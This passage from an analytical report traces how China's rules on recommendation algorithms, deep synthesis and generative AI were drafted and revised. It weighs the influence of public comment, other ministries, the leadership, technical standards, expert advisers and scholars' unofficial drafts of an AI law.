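The CAC's changes to the rules on content mostly made them stricter. The final algorithm rule requires a licence for online news services, bans synthetic fake news and limits platforms to news from state-approved sources. Companies must also take steps against "harmful" information, a category separate from illegal information. The final deep synthesis rule also bans fake news and illegal activities that "harm the image of the nation", and it requires providers to report illegal or harmful content to the authorities.

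These additions drew on older rules. Webster points out that the algorithm rule's ban on fake news parallels an article in the CAC's 2019 provisions on online audio and video. The ban was therefore not new for video platforms, but the algorithm rule extended it to other kinds of content, including text.

The CAC made one small concession on enforcement. The draft algorithm rule allowed fines for platforms that failed to promote mainstream content on their home pages. The final text keeps the duty but leaves the punishment to other laws and rules.

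Brussee argues that the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes had few consequences for economic development, so they were more purely about security than the later rule on generative AI. The content provisions fit that account well, but the changes to labels, technical suppliers and filing fit it less well because they reduced the burden on companies without any obvious gain for security.

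### What is known about the comments

The CAC takes comments from the public on its draft rules by email, by post and through a Ministry of Justice website, but according to Brussee, it never publishes them. Outsiders therefore don't know how many people or companies commented on these two drafts, who they were or what they asked for.

Companies and trade groups can publish their own submissions, but none on either draft is easy to find. Publishing one would not have been unusual. The US-China Business Council, for example, published comments on a different Chinese draft, on network security, complaining that parts of it went far beyond existing law (USCBC, 2021). Many Chinese companies may have preferred to raise objections privately.

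DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) collected the views of three outside specialists on the algorithm draft, as commentary for its readers rather than a submission to the CAC.

The official documents issued with the rules contain little about consultation. In the explanation attached to DigiChina's copy of the deep synthesis draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote that it had visited companies, research institutes and universities and held seminars with technical and legal experts. It named none of them, and all of this took place before the public saw the draft. The CAC's orders issuing the algorithm and deep synthesis rules do not mention public comments.

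### Public comment, other agencies or existing law?

The Personal Information Protection Law was passed before the CAC published the algorithm draft, so it was not a new development that the CAC had to respond to afterwards. An article translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, dates the law's passage to 20 August 2021, a week before the draft, and the draft's first article cites the law as part of its legal basis. The law may still have influenced the final wording on users' rights.

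Existing law better explains some of the changes to penalties. Besides raising the fines, the final algorithm rule added a clause giving priority to penalties set in higher law. A legality review is supposed to catch conflicts with higher law, so the clause could have come from the CAC's own lawyers.

Both final texts also added duties to review ethics and prevent telecom fraud. The CAC added the fraud duty to the algorithm rule in 2021, and China passed a law against telecom and online fraud in September 2022, between the draft and final text of the deep synthesis rule. The CAC may have added the duty to the deep synthesis rule because of that law, or to match the algorithm rule.

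The influence of other agencies is clearer. Besides the competition article, the final deep synthesis rule has a new article on online publishing, cultural activities, and audio and video programmes. Companies in these fields must also follow the rules of the departments for press and publication, culture and tourism, and radio and television. The article protects the authority of these departments, none of which signed the deep synthesis rule. A member of the public seems unlikely to have asked for it.

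Public comment is most plausible as a cause of the changes that reduced companies' work: the narrower label requirement, the separate category for technical suppliers and the softer wording on transparency. But the industry ministry, which signed both final rules, could also have asked for these changes, and Brussee warns that closed-door negotiations may continue while a draft is out for comment. In a timeline of the algorithm rule, Sheehan attributes the amendments to both public comment and the arrival of more regulators, but does not link any amendment to a particular comment.

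## Why was the generative AI rule rewritten after public comment?

The generative AI rule is the best evidence that public comment can matter in Chinese AI policy. Companies, lawyers and scholars published objections to the draft, and the CAC then softened many of the provisions they had criticized. But the CAC did not explain the changes, and other ministries and the country's leaders also had reasons to want a softer rule.

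The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then, according to Brussee, the term "generative artificial intelligence" had not appeared in any CAC policy document. Comments closed on 10 May, and the final text came out 64 days later, on 13 July. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final text. Of the 25 CAC documents that Brussee compared with their drafts, only one had changed more than this rule.

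Few outsiders expected an overhaul of the draft. Ten specialists discussed it that April in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, and none explicitly raised that possibility, though some allowed for smaller changes. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, wondered whether one clause on liability would survive, and Kimball Chen described the burden of the accuracy requirement "if enacted without revisions".

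### Research and internal use

The draft applied to services for the public and also to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions", as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A university laboratory therefore seemed to face the same rules as a chatbot company. The final text exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. For example, a bank can use a model to summarise its own documents without following the rule.

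Brussee counts this among the core principles that the CAC overturned, but the draft may have been narrower than it looked in English. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call the usual translation misleading. They read the Chinese sentence as covering research and development only when the developer also serves the public, and the grammar supports their reading. Toner had noticed that almost all of the draft's other articles applied only to providers of products and services. For pure research, the CAC's change may therefore have done more to clarify the rule than to loosen it.

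The exemption for internal use probably mattered more. The draft did not define "the public", so a company that licensed a chatbot for its own staff could not be sure whether the rule applied. *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, said the exemption eased this worry for many companies.

### The duty to be true and accurate

The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate" and companies to prevent false information. Companies also had to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" when training a model. A language model could hardly meet these requirements.

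A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word, based on the user's request and what it has generated so far. It learns what is likely from a huge amount of text, some of it wrong. This process alone doesn't check facts, so the model can produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. Developers can reduce errors with better data, further training and filters. But users can ask about anything, so no company can check every answer in advance, and under the draft a single false answer could put even a careful company in breach.

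Whether an output is false can also depend on what the user does with it. Brussee cites the lawyer Jeremy Daum's example of a drawing of a dragon, which may represent folklore accurately even though dragons do not exist. Similarly, a novelist could ask a chatbot for an invented news report, and a fraudster could pass the same text off as real. The company can't tell from the text alone which user has broken a rule. Chen pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the draft also did not make clear whether an accurate but incomplete answer would count as true.

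The requirement for training data was also hard to meet. Developers collect much of their data from the open internet, in quantities too large to verify item by item. Data that reflects diverse opinions will also contain mistaken ones, so the demands for diversity and accuracy could conflict.

The final text, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires companies to take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to improve the accuracy and reliability of output. It uses similar wording for training data. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a shift from regulating outcomes to regulating conduct. After a false answer, a company can defend itself by showing what it did to prevent errors. Some false output remains illegal, because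 the final text still lists "fake and harmful information" among the kinds of content that companies may not generate.

Brussee traces the original duty to the CAC's existing rules for online content, which make whoever produces, hosts or spreads information legally responsible for it. Those rules are easier to apply to a news site, where an editor can read an article before it appears, than to a chatbot that writes a new answer for each user.

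### Deadlines, identity checks and penalties

When a service produced content that broke the rule, the draft gave the company three months to prevent a recurrence through retraining or similar methods. The day after comments closed, Duan, Cai and Zou (2023), also writing for Han Kun, explained in *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that this would be hard because engineers struggle to identify what in a model led to a particular output and to retrain the model so that the output does not return. The final text drops the deadline but still names retraining as a way to correct the model. It also adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

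The CAC also deleted the requirement that users give their real identities. Jia and Wang (2023) concluded in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that people could now technically use the services anonymously. That was probably too optimistic, because the deep synthesis rule already required identity checks for most generative AI. Duan, Cai and Jin warned that companies might still have to check identities under other rules. They suggested that the CAC dropped the clause because chatbots mostly converse with users rather than publish to the world, and because a company that supplies a model to other firms' apps can't easily check who uses them.

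The draft allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no higher law applied, and orders to suspend or end a service. The final text keeps suspension but drops the fines and the power to end a service. Companies can still face heavier penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The CAC had removed the fines from its deep synthesis rule the previous year, so this change may have had little to do with the comments on generative AI.

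The table lists other changes. Several made compliance easier, but a few added controls or reduced protection for users.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service, before it opens to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned, unless other law provided otherwise | No specific ban |
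| Giving users' input to others | Banned, unless other law provided otherwise | Banned if illegal |
| Collecting unnecessary personal information | No specific provision | Banned |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Companies must protect all users | Companies must protect minors |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for breaches of business ethics | Act against illegal use, starting with a warning if appropriate; keep records and report it |
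| Copyright in training data | Data may not contain infringing content | Training may not infringe other people's lawful rights |
| Base models | No provision | Must come from lawful sources |
| Services from abroad | No separate enforcement clause | The CAC can call for technical measures against services that break the rules |

The relaxed privacy provisions disadvantaged users. As Duan, Cai and Jin pointed out, companies gained more freedom to use people's conversations to improve their models.

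The CAC also kept its strongest means of controlling content. Companies are still responsible, as producers, for what their services generate, including when they supply a model to another company through a programming interface. Toner had wondered about this clause. The final list of banned content drops anything that "may upset economic order or social order", but adds content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image.

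### New clauses on development

The final text puts more weight on both development and security than the draft did. The draft had one article supporting innovation, and its opening article named healthy development as an aim but didn't mention national security. The final text adds national security to its aims and commits the state to treat development and security as equally important. It also commits the state to regulate in a "tolerant and cautious" way, with different rules for different types of service.

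Two longer articles encourage the use of AI across the economy, Chinese-made chips and software, shared computing power, and public platforms for training data. They contain no budgets, deadlines or duties that a company could enforce against an agency. They were useful mainly as a signal to officials and investors that the government wanted the industry to grow.

The CAC also changed the title from "measures" to "interim measures". Brussee takes this as a sign that the rules could change as the technology developed. The new title did not make the rules less binding.

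### What commenters asked for

The CAC did not publish the comments it received, but Brussee reports that experts in China published several critical articles and also submitted them to the CAC. One was a set of five suggestions by Xu Xu and colleagues, which Brussee cites as an example of experts recommending a softer approach to protect technological development. It appeared on 24 April 2023, 29 days before the CAC adopted the rule, so officials had time to use it. No comparable submission is known for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

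Another proposal matches the final text more closely. The draft required a security assessment for every generative AI service open to the public, as though all could influence public opinion. According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the assessment to services that could. The CAC adopted that limit, which its existing rules already used.

Much of the published criticism concerned what was technically possible. Practising lawyers and people in the industry doubted that companies could guarantee the authenticity of data taken from the open internet or generated by other models. Duan and colleagues objected to the accuracy duty and the retraining deadline. They also questioned whether a company should always be held responsible for illegal output when users could find ways to make a model produce it. They noted the argument that strict copyright limits would leave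 developers with poorer data.

An associate professor of law went further in China Daily (2023), arguing that developers should not have to review the legality of generated content and should face civil liability for using copyrighted works only when the use was commercial. The professor also hoped the final version would lower the industry's legal and operating costs. The article appeared in a state newspaper during the comment period, which shows that criticism of the draft was publicly acceptable.

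Not everyone asked for a lighter rule. Liu (2023), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, stressed the risks of fraud, bias, deepfakes and invasions of privacy in *Time to specify AI service management norms*. Liu wanted comprehensive technical, legal and ethical standards, but also wanted them balanced against technological development.

| Proposal or objection | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
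| Limit security assessments to services that can influence opinion | Seven scholars, reported by Sun and Zeng | Adopted |
| Companies can't guarantee accurate output or training data | Duan and colleagues; industry representatives | Reduced to a duty to take effective measures |
| Companies may be unable to prevent repeat violations within three months | Duan and colleagues | Deadline removed |
| Companies should not answer for everything a user makes a model produce | Duan and colleagues; the law professor in China Daily | Producer responsibility kept |
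| Strict copyright limits could harm training | Duan and colleagues | Wording changed, but no exception for training |
| Companies should face civil liability only for commercial use of copyrighted works | The law professor in China Daily | Not adopted |
| Set comprehensive standards for safety and ethics | Liu | Some duties added; technical standards followed |

The CAC gave way on requirements that commenters said could not work, but largely kept its position on who was responsible for content. This is consistent with the CAC using comments to make its controls workable, though officials could have learned about the same technical problems from another ministry.

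### Did the comments persuade the CAC?

The main evidence that public comments influenced the rewrite is how closely the revisions match the criticism. Duan, Cai and Jin credited feedback from the public and industry the day after the final text came out. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, an August 2023 article from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, also concluded that the CAC had been receptive to comments and industry concerns. Sun and Zeng name companies and research institutes whose views appear to have influenced the text. The companies include Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and the institutes are affiliated with government bodies such as the industry ministry.

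All these writers infer the influence of comments at least partly from the changes to the rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does not mention public comments in its official questions and answers on the final rule. The affiliated institutes also make it hard to separate public comment from lobbying inside the government. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, introduced industry standards for generative AI that more than 40 organisations, including Baidu and SenseTime, had helped to draft. A company could therefore have made the same complaint to the CAC both directly and through an institute close to the industry ministry.

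Commenters could have influenced the rewrite despite the short time available. The CAC adopted the text at a meeting only 13 days after comments closed, but officials could have acted on criticism at any time in the 42 days between the draft's publication and that meeting. Outsiders could not tell how far the work had got. On 23 June, a month after the text was adopted, Sun and Zeng wrote that it was now the CAC's turn to consider the comments.

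### Did the economic ministries win an internal dispute?

Public criticism can help a ministry that has failed to get its way in private. For instance, if the industry ministry had already told the CAC that the accuracy duty was unworkable, objections from well-known companies and scholars would have strengthened its case. Brussee notes earlier research that found Chinese agencies using consultation to break bureaucratic stalemates, and argues that consultation can bring competing priorities into the open, in this case security and development.

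The list of signatories gives this explanation some support. The six agencies that signed with the CAC included the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Neither had signed the two earlier AI rules. Sun and Zeng point out that promoting AI is the job of these two bodies and the industry ministry, not the CAC. The new clauses on chips, computing power and public data fit their work much better than that of an internet regulator, so the CAC seems unlikely to have written them alone.

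But the extra signatures are weak evidence of why the duties on companies were softened. Sheehan records that the CAC also issued its drafts on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis alone, then brought in other agencies for the final versions. Neither of those rules changed this much. The six agencies also included the Ministry of Public Security, which had no obvious reason to want weaker controls. No published minutes, leaked draft or official's account shows which ministry asked for what, or that the ministries disagreed at all.

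### Did the country's leaders change their priorities?

On 28 April 2023, while the draft was still open for comment, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body below its Standing Committee. The first reason the CAC gives for the final rule in its questions and answers is Xi's instruction at a Politburo meeting to value the development of general AI, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The CAC therefore had a new and very authoritative reason to reconsider a draft that treated AI mainly as a source of dangerous content.

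Rivalry with the United States made the drawbacks of a strict rule clearer. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of the advanced chips that Chinese companies needed to train large models. MERICS argues that this competition put the CAC's security-first approach in open conflict with China's ambitions for innovation. Brussee adds that companies could have argued that slower development was itself a security risk because it would leave China further behind the United States.

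The chip controls alone can't explain why the CAC changed its mind between April and July. They were already six months old when the CAC published the draft, and ChatGPT was already famous. The Politburo's instruction fits the dates better, but it called for attention to risk as well as development and didn't mention retraining deadlines or training data. Chinese regulators also routinely present their rules as carrying out the leadership's decisions, as the CAC had done with the draft deep synthesis rule.

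Jia and Wang cite as another sign of high-level support Premier Li Qiang's encouraging message to representatives of leading internet companies, whom he met on 12 July, the day before the rule came out. The agency heads had signed the rule two days before that meeting, so Li's remarks could not have changed the text. At most, the government may have timed the meeting and the rule's release to reassure the industry together.

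According to Sheehan's work on the two earlier rules, Xi and other leaders set broad priorities, while officials, academics and company researchers worked out most of the details. This is further evidence that the revision was not simply ordered from the top. The generative AI rule could have followed the same pattern. A signal from the Politburo may have made a softer text politically safe, commenters may have shown which duties were impractical, and the economic ministries may have added the clauses on development.

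This combined account is the most plausible, partly because each explanation covers changes that the others do not explain well. Haste may also have contributed. Sheehan wrote in the DigiChina forum that the CAC had "rushed out" the draft once ChatGPT took off and Chinese companies raced to build competitors. A text written that quickly was likely to need more corrections than one prepared over several years, whoever pointed out the faults.

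### What did the CAC keep through technical standards?

The final rule did not define an "effective measure". In Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, lawyers at Covington suggested that regulators may have left several of the rule's provisions vague on purpose, to leave room for later guidance.

Much of that guidance came from TC260, a technical standards committee under the CAC. According to Sun and Zeng, the committee published two lists between May and July 2023, while the rule was being revised. Together they contained 48 planned national standards, three of them specifically on generative AI. The CAC could therefore accept looser wording in the rule, knowing that more detailed requirements were coming.

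In October 2023, three months after the final rule, TC260 published draft security requirements for generative AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes provisions on training data, model security, protective measures and security assessments, all meant to help implement the rule. Brussee says the requirements also cover "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model produce forbidden output.

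This method suits generative AI better than the older practice of blocking forbidden words. Paul Triolo, another participant in the DigiChina forum, argued that keyword censorship would not work on systems that produce a new answer to each question. A company has to influence the model's likely answers through its training data and further training based on human feedback, then test the result. The draft rule had required acceptable output without specifying how to achieve it, whereas the technical requirements set out what companies should do during development and how to check the results.

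The committee's work later led to a national standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The translation's introduction says the standard addresses some cybersecurity problems but focuses mainly on content the Party finds objectionable, from pornography, hate speech and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The political concerns behind the original rule therefore remained central, even though companies no longer had to guarantee that every answer was true.

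The planned standards were "recommended" ones, which, unlike departmental rules, do not normally bind companies. But a company that must pass a security assessment has a strong reason to follow them. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rule took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their algorithm filings and "received approval" to offer generative AI to the public. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether the rule had required all eleven to file or some had done so as a precaution. Either way, companies were seeking the CAC's approval before opening chatbots to the public, although the final rule no longer said explicitly that the assessment had to come first.

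## How do experts and companies shape a draft outside public comment?

Much of the advice behind China's AI rules reaches the CAC before the public sees a draft. Officials consult scholars, think tanks and companies they choose, mostly in private. Researchers can often find where an idea in a rule first appeared, but finding out who got it into the text is much harder. Even in the two best-documented cases, the evidence on that point is incomplete.

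### Expert advice in practice

When the CAC writes a rule, it only has to consult experts, who may have a stake in the result. It doesn't need the independent expert review that a city government needs for a technical decision.

In practice, the CAC seems to consult far more people than the law requires. Sheehan, who spoke to advisers involved in drafting the algorithm rule, reports that more than a hundred experts may contribute to a single rule. The CAC has long experience of controlling online content but knows less about the technical and legal details of regulating AI, so it holds workshops, commissions reports and talks informally with academics, think tanks and companies. Some advisers only offer comments, while others write parts of the rule, occasionally in a formal "expert drafting small group".

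Having scholars help draft a rule falls short of the independent review that a city has to arrange, because a scholar who helped write a clause can hardly give a detached opinion on whether the rule needs it. The CAC may also ask people who weren't involved in the drafting to check the result, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

The choice of advisers depends partly on which of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus leads the work, because bureau heads have their own networks, and some lean towards lawyers, others towards engineers. Sheehan infers the lead bureau from the one that receives the public's comments. On that evidence, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the rule on generative AI. Different advisers may therefore have shaped the generative AI draft, which could be another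 reason it needed so much rewriting, though nobody has shown this.

The people involved are hard to identify because the membership of a drafting group often stays private, though the CAC sometimes announces legal advisers to the organisation as a whole and some scholars publicise their own role. Sheehan names Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as notable voices in the debate on AI governance, but that doesn't mean any of them drafted a particular clause.

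Experts' published comments on a decision are poor evidence of what they advised beforehand. After the CAC issued a rule on online audio and video in 2019, its website carried an analysis praising the rule for meeting the public's urgent demands. Scholars who campaign for a policy may also explain why the government has not adopted it. Zhang Linghan helped write an unofficial draft of a national AI law. When the State Council dropped the AI bill from its 2025 list of planned legislation, Zhang argued in the newspaper Legal Daily that the change did not make a law any less necessary or urgent, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). Zhang may well have believed this, but the Legal Daily article doesn't show whether Zhang or anyone else had privately advised against the change.

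### Who the advisers work for

The most influential think tank in this field is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which the industry ministry supervises. CAICT also effectively runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include private and state-owned companies, universities and government bodies. Several ministries had the alliance set up in 2017.

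In early 2019 the CAC asked the alliance to form a committee on AI and online content. CAICT, Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led it. According to slides the alliance posted in 2020, which Sheehan found, the committee spent its first year on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and software for detecting illegal content. It held workshops with academics, think tanks and the big platforms.

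The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread a healthy online culture. It also wrote technical requirements, and by 2020 the alliance was offering to test and certify news recommendation systems. The 2021 algorithm rule also covered user choice and approved content, but as legal duties. The committee had given officials a chance to try out ideas on companies before making them binding, although no published document shows that the CAC copied its work.

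CAICT's place under the industry ministry, which signed all three main AI rules, also makes it harder to tell who influenced a draft. If CAICT's specialists advised the CAC, they could have brought in their ministry's views long before the CAC formally asked the ministry for comments, and an outsider would see only expert advice.

CAICT's role has since extended to AI safety. In September 2023 the alliance founded a committee on the safety and security of AI and put Shi Lin, the CAICT director who had led the 2019 committee, in charge. That December it previewed a new framework for managing AI risks.

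Most of the prominent advisers work for different parts of the state, and the CAC often uses experts from think tanks under other ministries. Sheehan credits the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, a state university, with sophisticated reports on what China can learn from how other countries govern algorithms. The Ministry of Science and Technology has its own expert committee, which published principles for AI governance in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, home of the best-known unofficial AI law, answers to the State Council.

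### How ideas reach a rule

Sheehan describes the making of AI rules as a funnel with four layers. A change in technology, business or society creates a problem. Party ideology and Xi Jinping's stated priorities determine how officials understand it and which solutions they will consider. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue about what to do, in a layer Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, Party bodies and ministries turn some of those ideas into a rule. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

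The algorithm rule went through all four. By 2016 Toutiao, a ByteDance app that used an algorithm to select stories, had become China's most popular news app. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily answered in an editorial that algorithms made editors even more necessary. In September 2017 it published attacks on recommendation algorithms on its website on three consecutive days, ending with a call for better regulation. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the following year it gave the industry alliance its assignment.

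Sheehan thinks AI is unusually open to debate because many of the questions are technical and new, so ministries and state companies have not yet spent decades defending their positions. But few participants will oppose the Party's ideology, and no proposal that contradicts Xi will get far.

Sheehan starts with a finished rule and traces its terms and requirements backwards. This is a good way to find earlier appearances of an idea, but Sheehan warns in a note to the chart of the algorithm rule's origins that the lines between events do not necessarily mean that one caused the next. The method also tends to miss proposals that didn't make it into a rule, so it can't show how often scholars and companies try to influence a rule and fail.

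### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

Chinese officials originally wanted to regulate deepfakes. The usual Chinese term, *shendu weizao* ("deep forgery"), entered mainstream discussion in February 2019, when an internet user replaced an actress's face in a clip from a 1990s television drama and the video went viral. Two months later, legislators working on the civil code proposed banning people from using information technology to fake someone's likeness. That summer, the face-swapping app Zao topped Apple's Chinese app store, causing another outcry. In November, the CAC and two other agencies issued their rule on online audio and video. The rule required conspicuous labels on fabricated material made with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

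Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and has games, streaming and film businesses, so it could use AI-generated media in many of its products. A strict rule on "forgery" might have blocked those uses. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report on AI-generated content that proposed a different term, *shendu hecheng*, or "deep synthesis".

The institute argued that calling all AI-generated content deepfakes was "amateur and unscientific" and unfairly stigmatised the technology. It described uses in entertainment, education and health care. It also acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and reviewed American and European proposals for dealing with them. But it advised governments not to rush into regulation and to leave room for useful applications.

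According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. It became somewhat more common over the next year and a half, although the Party's Central Committee still used the word "deepfakes" when it called for rules in December 2020. In January 2022 the CAC published its draft rule on deep synthesis, and the word "deepfake" appeared only in an accompanying explanation.

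It is unclear what happened inside the CAC between those two dates. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for the new term, or drafters may have picked it up from the wider discussion. Tencent may also have suggested it through the industry alliance's committee, which in January 2020 had asked companies to describe their deepfake software and send recommendations, but no published submission shows this.

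Even so, there is fairly good evidence that Tencent's report influenced the name, because the term was so rare before. The evidence that it influenced the rule's scope is weaker. The institute had widened the subject from fake faces to AI-generated media in general, and the CAC's definition was similarly broad, covering text and image enhancement. But the CAC might have wanted a broad rule anyway.

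If the report did contribute to the broader scope, it partly backfired, because Tencent had wanted to separate useful applications from malicious ones and the CAC put both under the same rule. Sheehan suggests the result may have been a milder rule that applied to far more of the industry.

### How delivery workers got into the algorithm rule

A public scandal led to the algorithm rule's protections for workers, which have no obvious connection with the CAC's usual work of policing online content. By 2020 about six million people delivered restaurant meals in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, predicted delivery times and set pay. As the companies competed, they cut pay and the time allowed for deliveries, and riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to keep up.

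Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping, had spent years surveying delivery workers. They drew on American research, notably Nick Seaver's work on algorithms as a form of culture. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu*, which belongs to a state-owned publishing house, used their findings in a long investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". In it, a rider described seeing another rider die at a junction and carrying on because his own order was late.

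The article spread quickly. Ele.me responded by letting customers offer to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible delivery time. Critics complained that the companies were passing the problem on to customers, and state media joined in. The government responded the following summer.

| Date | Document | What it contained on delivery algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | *Renwu* article | Evidence that delivery deadlines pushed riders into danger |
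| 7 July 2021 | State Council statement on platform workers | A call for platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay |
| Later in July 2021 | Guidance from seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC | An instruction to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm" |
| 27 August 2021 | CAC's draft algorithm rule | Duties to protect workers' rights and improve the algorithms for pay, hours and orders |
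| 31 December 2021 | Final algorithm rule, as signed | The same duties, with specific mentions of pay, rest and holidays |

The link between the State Council's statement and the draft rule is easy to see, because they came seven weeks apart and asked for much the same thing. The article's influence on the statement is less certain. Ten months separated them, and other pressures were building. Delivery workers had been striking more often, and the government had begun its campaign against the big platforms, helped by Xi's "common prosperity" drive to narrow the wealth gap. The State Council might have acted without the article.

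The best evidence for the article's influence comes from advisers who worked on the rule. They told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for the worker protections. Sheehan does not identify them, and no published document confirms their account. It is still plausible, because part of the CAC's job is to monitor and censor online discussion, which makes it unusually sensitive to public anger. The advisers may also have been explaining why the subject came up, with the authority to act on it coming from the State Council's statement.

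The delivery companies did make some changes. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan wrote in its filing with the algorithm registry that its system produced four estimates of the delivery time and used the longest. It is doubtful that riders' lives improved much, as anecdotal reports still describe gruelling and insecure work.

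The government took up the riders' complaints, but riders had much less access to policymakers than the people who wrote about them. Police often detained strike leaders. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser.

### Unofficial drafts of a national AI law

Scholars have also tried to influence AI policy by writing complete draft laws. In August 2023, a few months after the State Council announced that it would work on an AI law, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui published a "model law". The text had no official status, and the team described it as a reference for legislators.

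The model law would create a "negative list" of AI activities that need a government permit before anyone develops or releases the product. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, pointed out that the drafters had not explained how officials should compile the list. The model law also sets stricter rules for foundation models, which are large models that serve many purposes. Their developers would need a body made up mostly of outsiders to report on them each year. Other articles would require human control of AI systems, including autonomous ones.

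The team has kept revising its proposal. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists thirty contributors and keeps a risk-based licensing system.

A rival draft came from a group that included Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law. CSET's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, summarises the draft as setting out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. The draft would also protect works that people create with AI's help and let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, which the CAC's generative AI rule does not allow.

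Zhejiang University also released a draft AI law, with 99 articles, on 24 September 2026, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) described it as partly a response to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on smaller firms. Companies can thus have their complaints reflected in a proposed law through a university, without putting their names to them.

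The university published a second version on 7 November. Yang Feng (2026) reports in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* that it has more detailed provisions on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They cover questions such as who bears the loss if an agent orders the wrong meal, and whether a user's consent is enough to let an agent operate inside another company's app.

It is too early to say whether any of the scholars' proposals will become law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the government has not published an official draft to compare them with. The nearest official text is the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. The draft amendment described in Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) supported AI research and infrastructure and called for better ethical standards and risk monitoring. The scholars' drafts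 share some of these aims, but the aims were already common in Chinese policy. Xinhua mentions none of the scholars' more distinctive ideas, such as the negative list or the freedom to train on copyrighted work.

An earlier case suggests that an official invitation to work on a law does not guarantee influence over the final text. At a government office's request, a team that included the scholar Zhou Hanhua produced a draft privacy law in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. By the time officials returned to it, technology and law had changed, and DigiChina finds little of the 2005 text in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. In other cases, the legislature has drawn directly on scholars' drafts in writing its own.

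The scholars also disagree about whether a single law should come soon. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same law institute as Zhou Hui, was interviewed for Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026). Zhi favoured continuing with rules for particular fields and writing a unified law once the conditions were right, because a law that tried to cover everything could end up as empty principles. In the meantime, Zhi wanted to move algorithm filing and security assessments from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. The government has so far proceeded much as Zhi recommends, but Zhi was partly describing what it already did, so this is weak evidence of Zhi's influence.

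### Do agencies choose advisers who already agree with them?

The CAC can choose to consult people who will tell it what it wants to hear. Bureau heads draw on their existing contacts, and an adviser who hopes to be invited again has a reason to be agreeable. The public usually can't find out who was consulted, let alone who was left out. Adding advisers would not solve this if they all came from the same circles.

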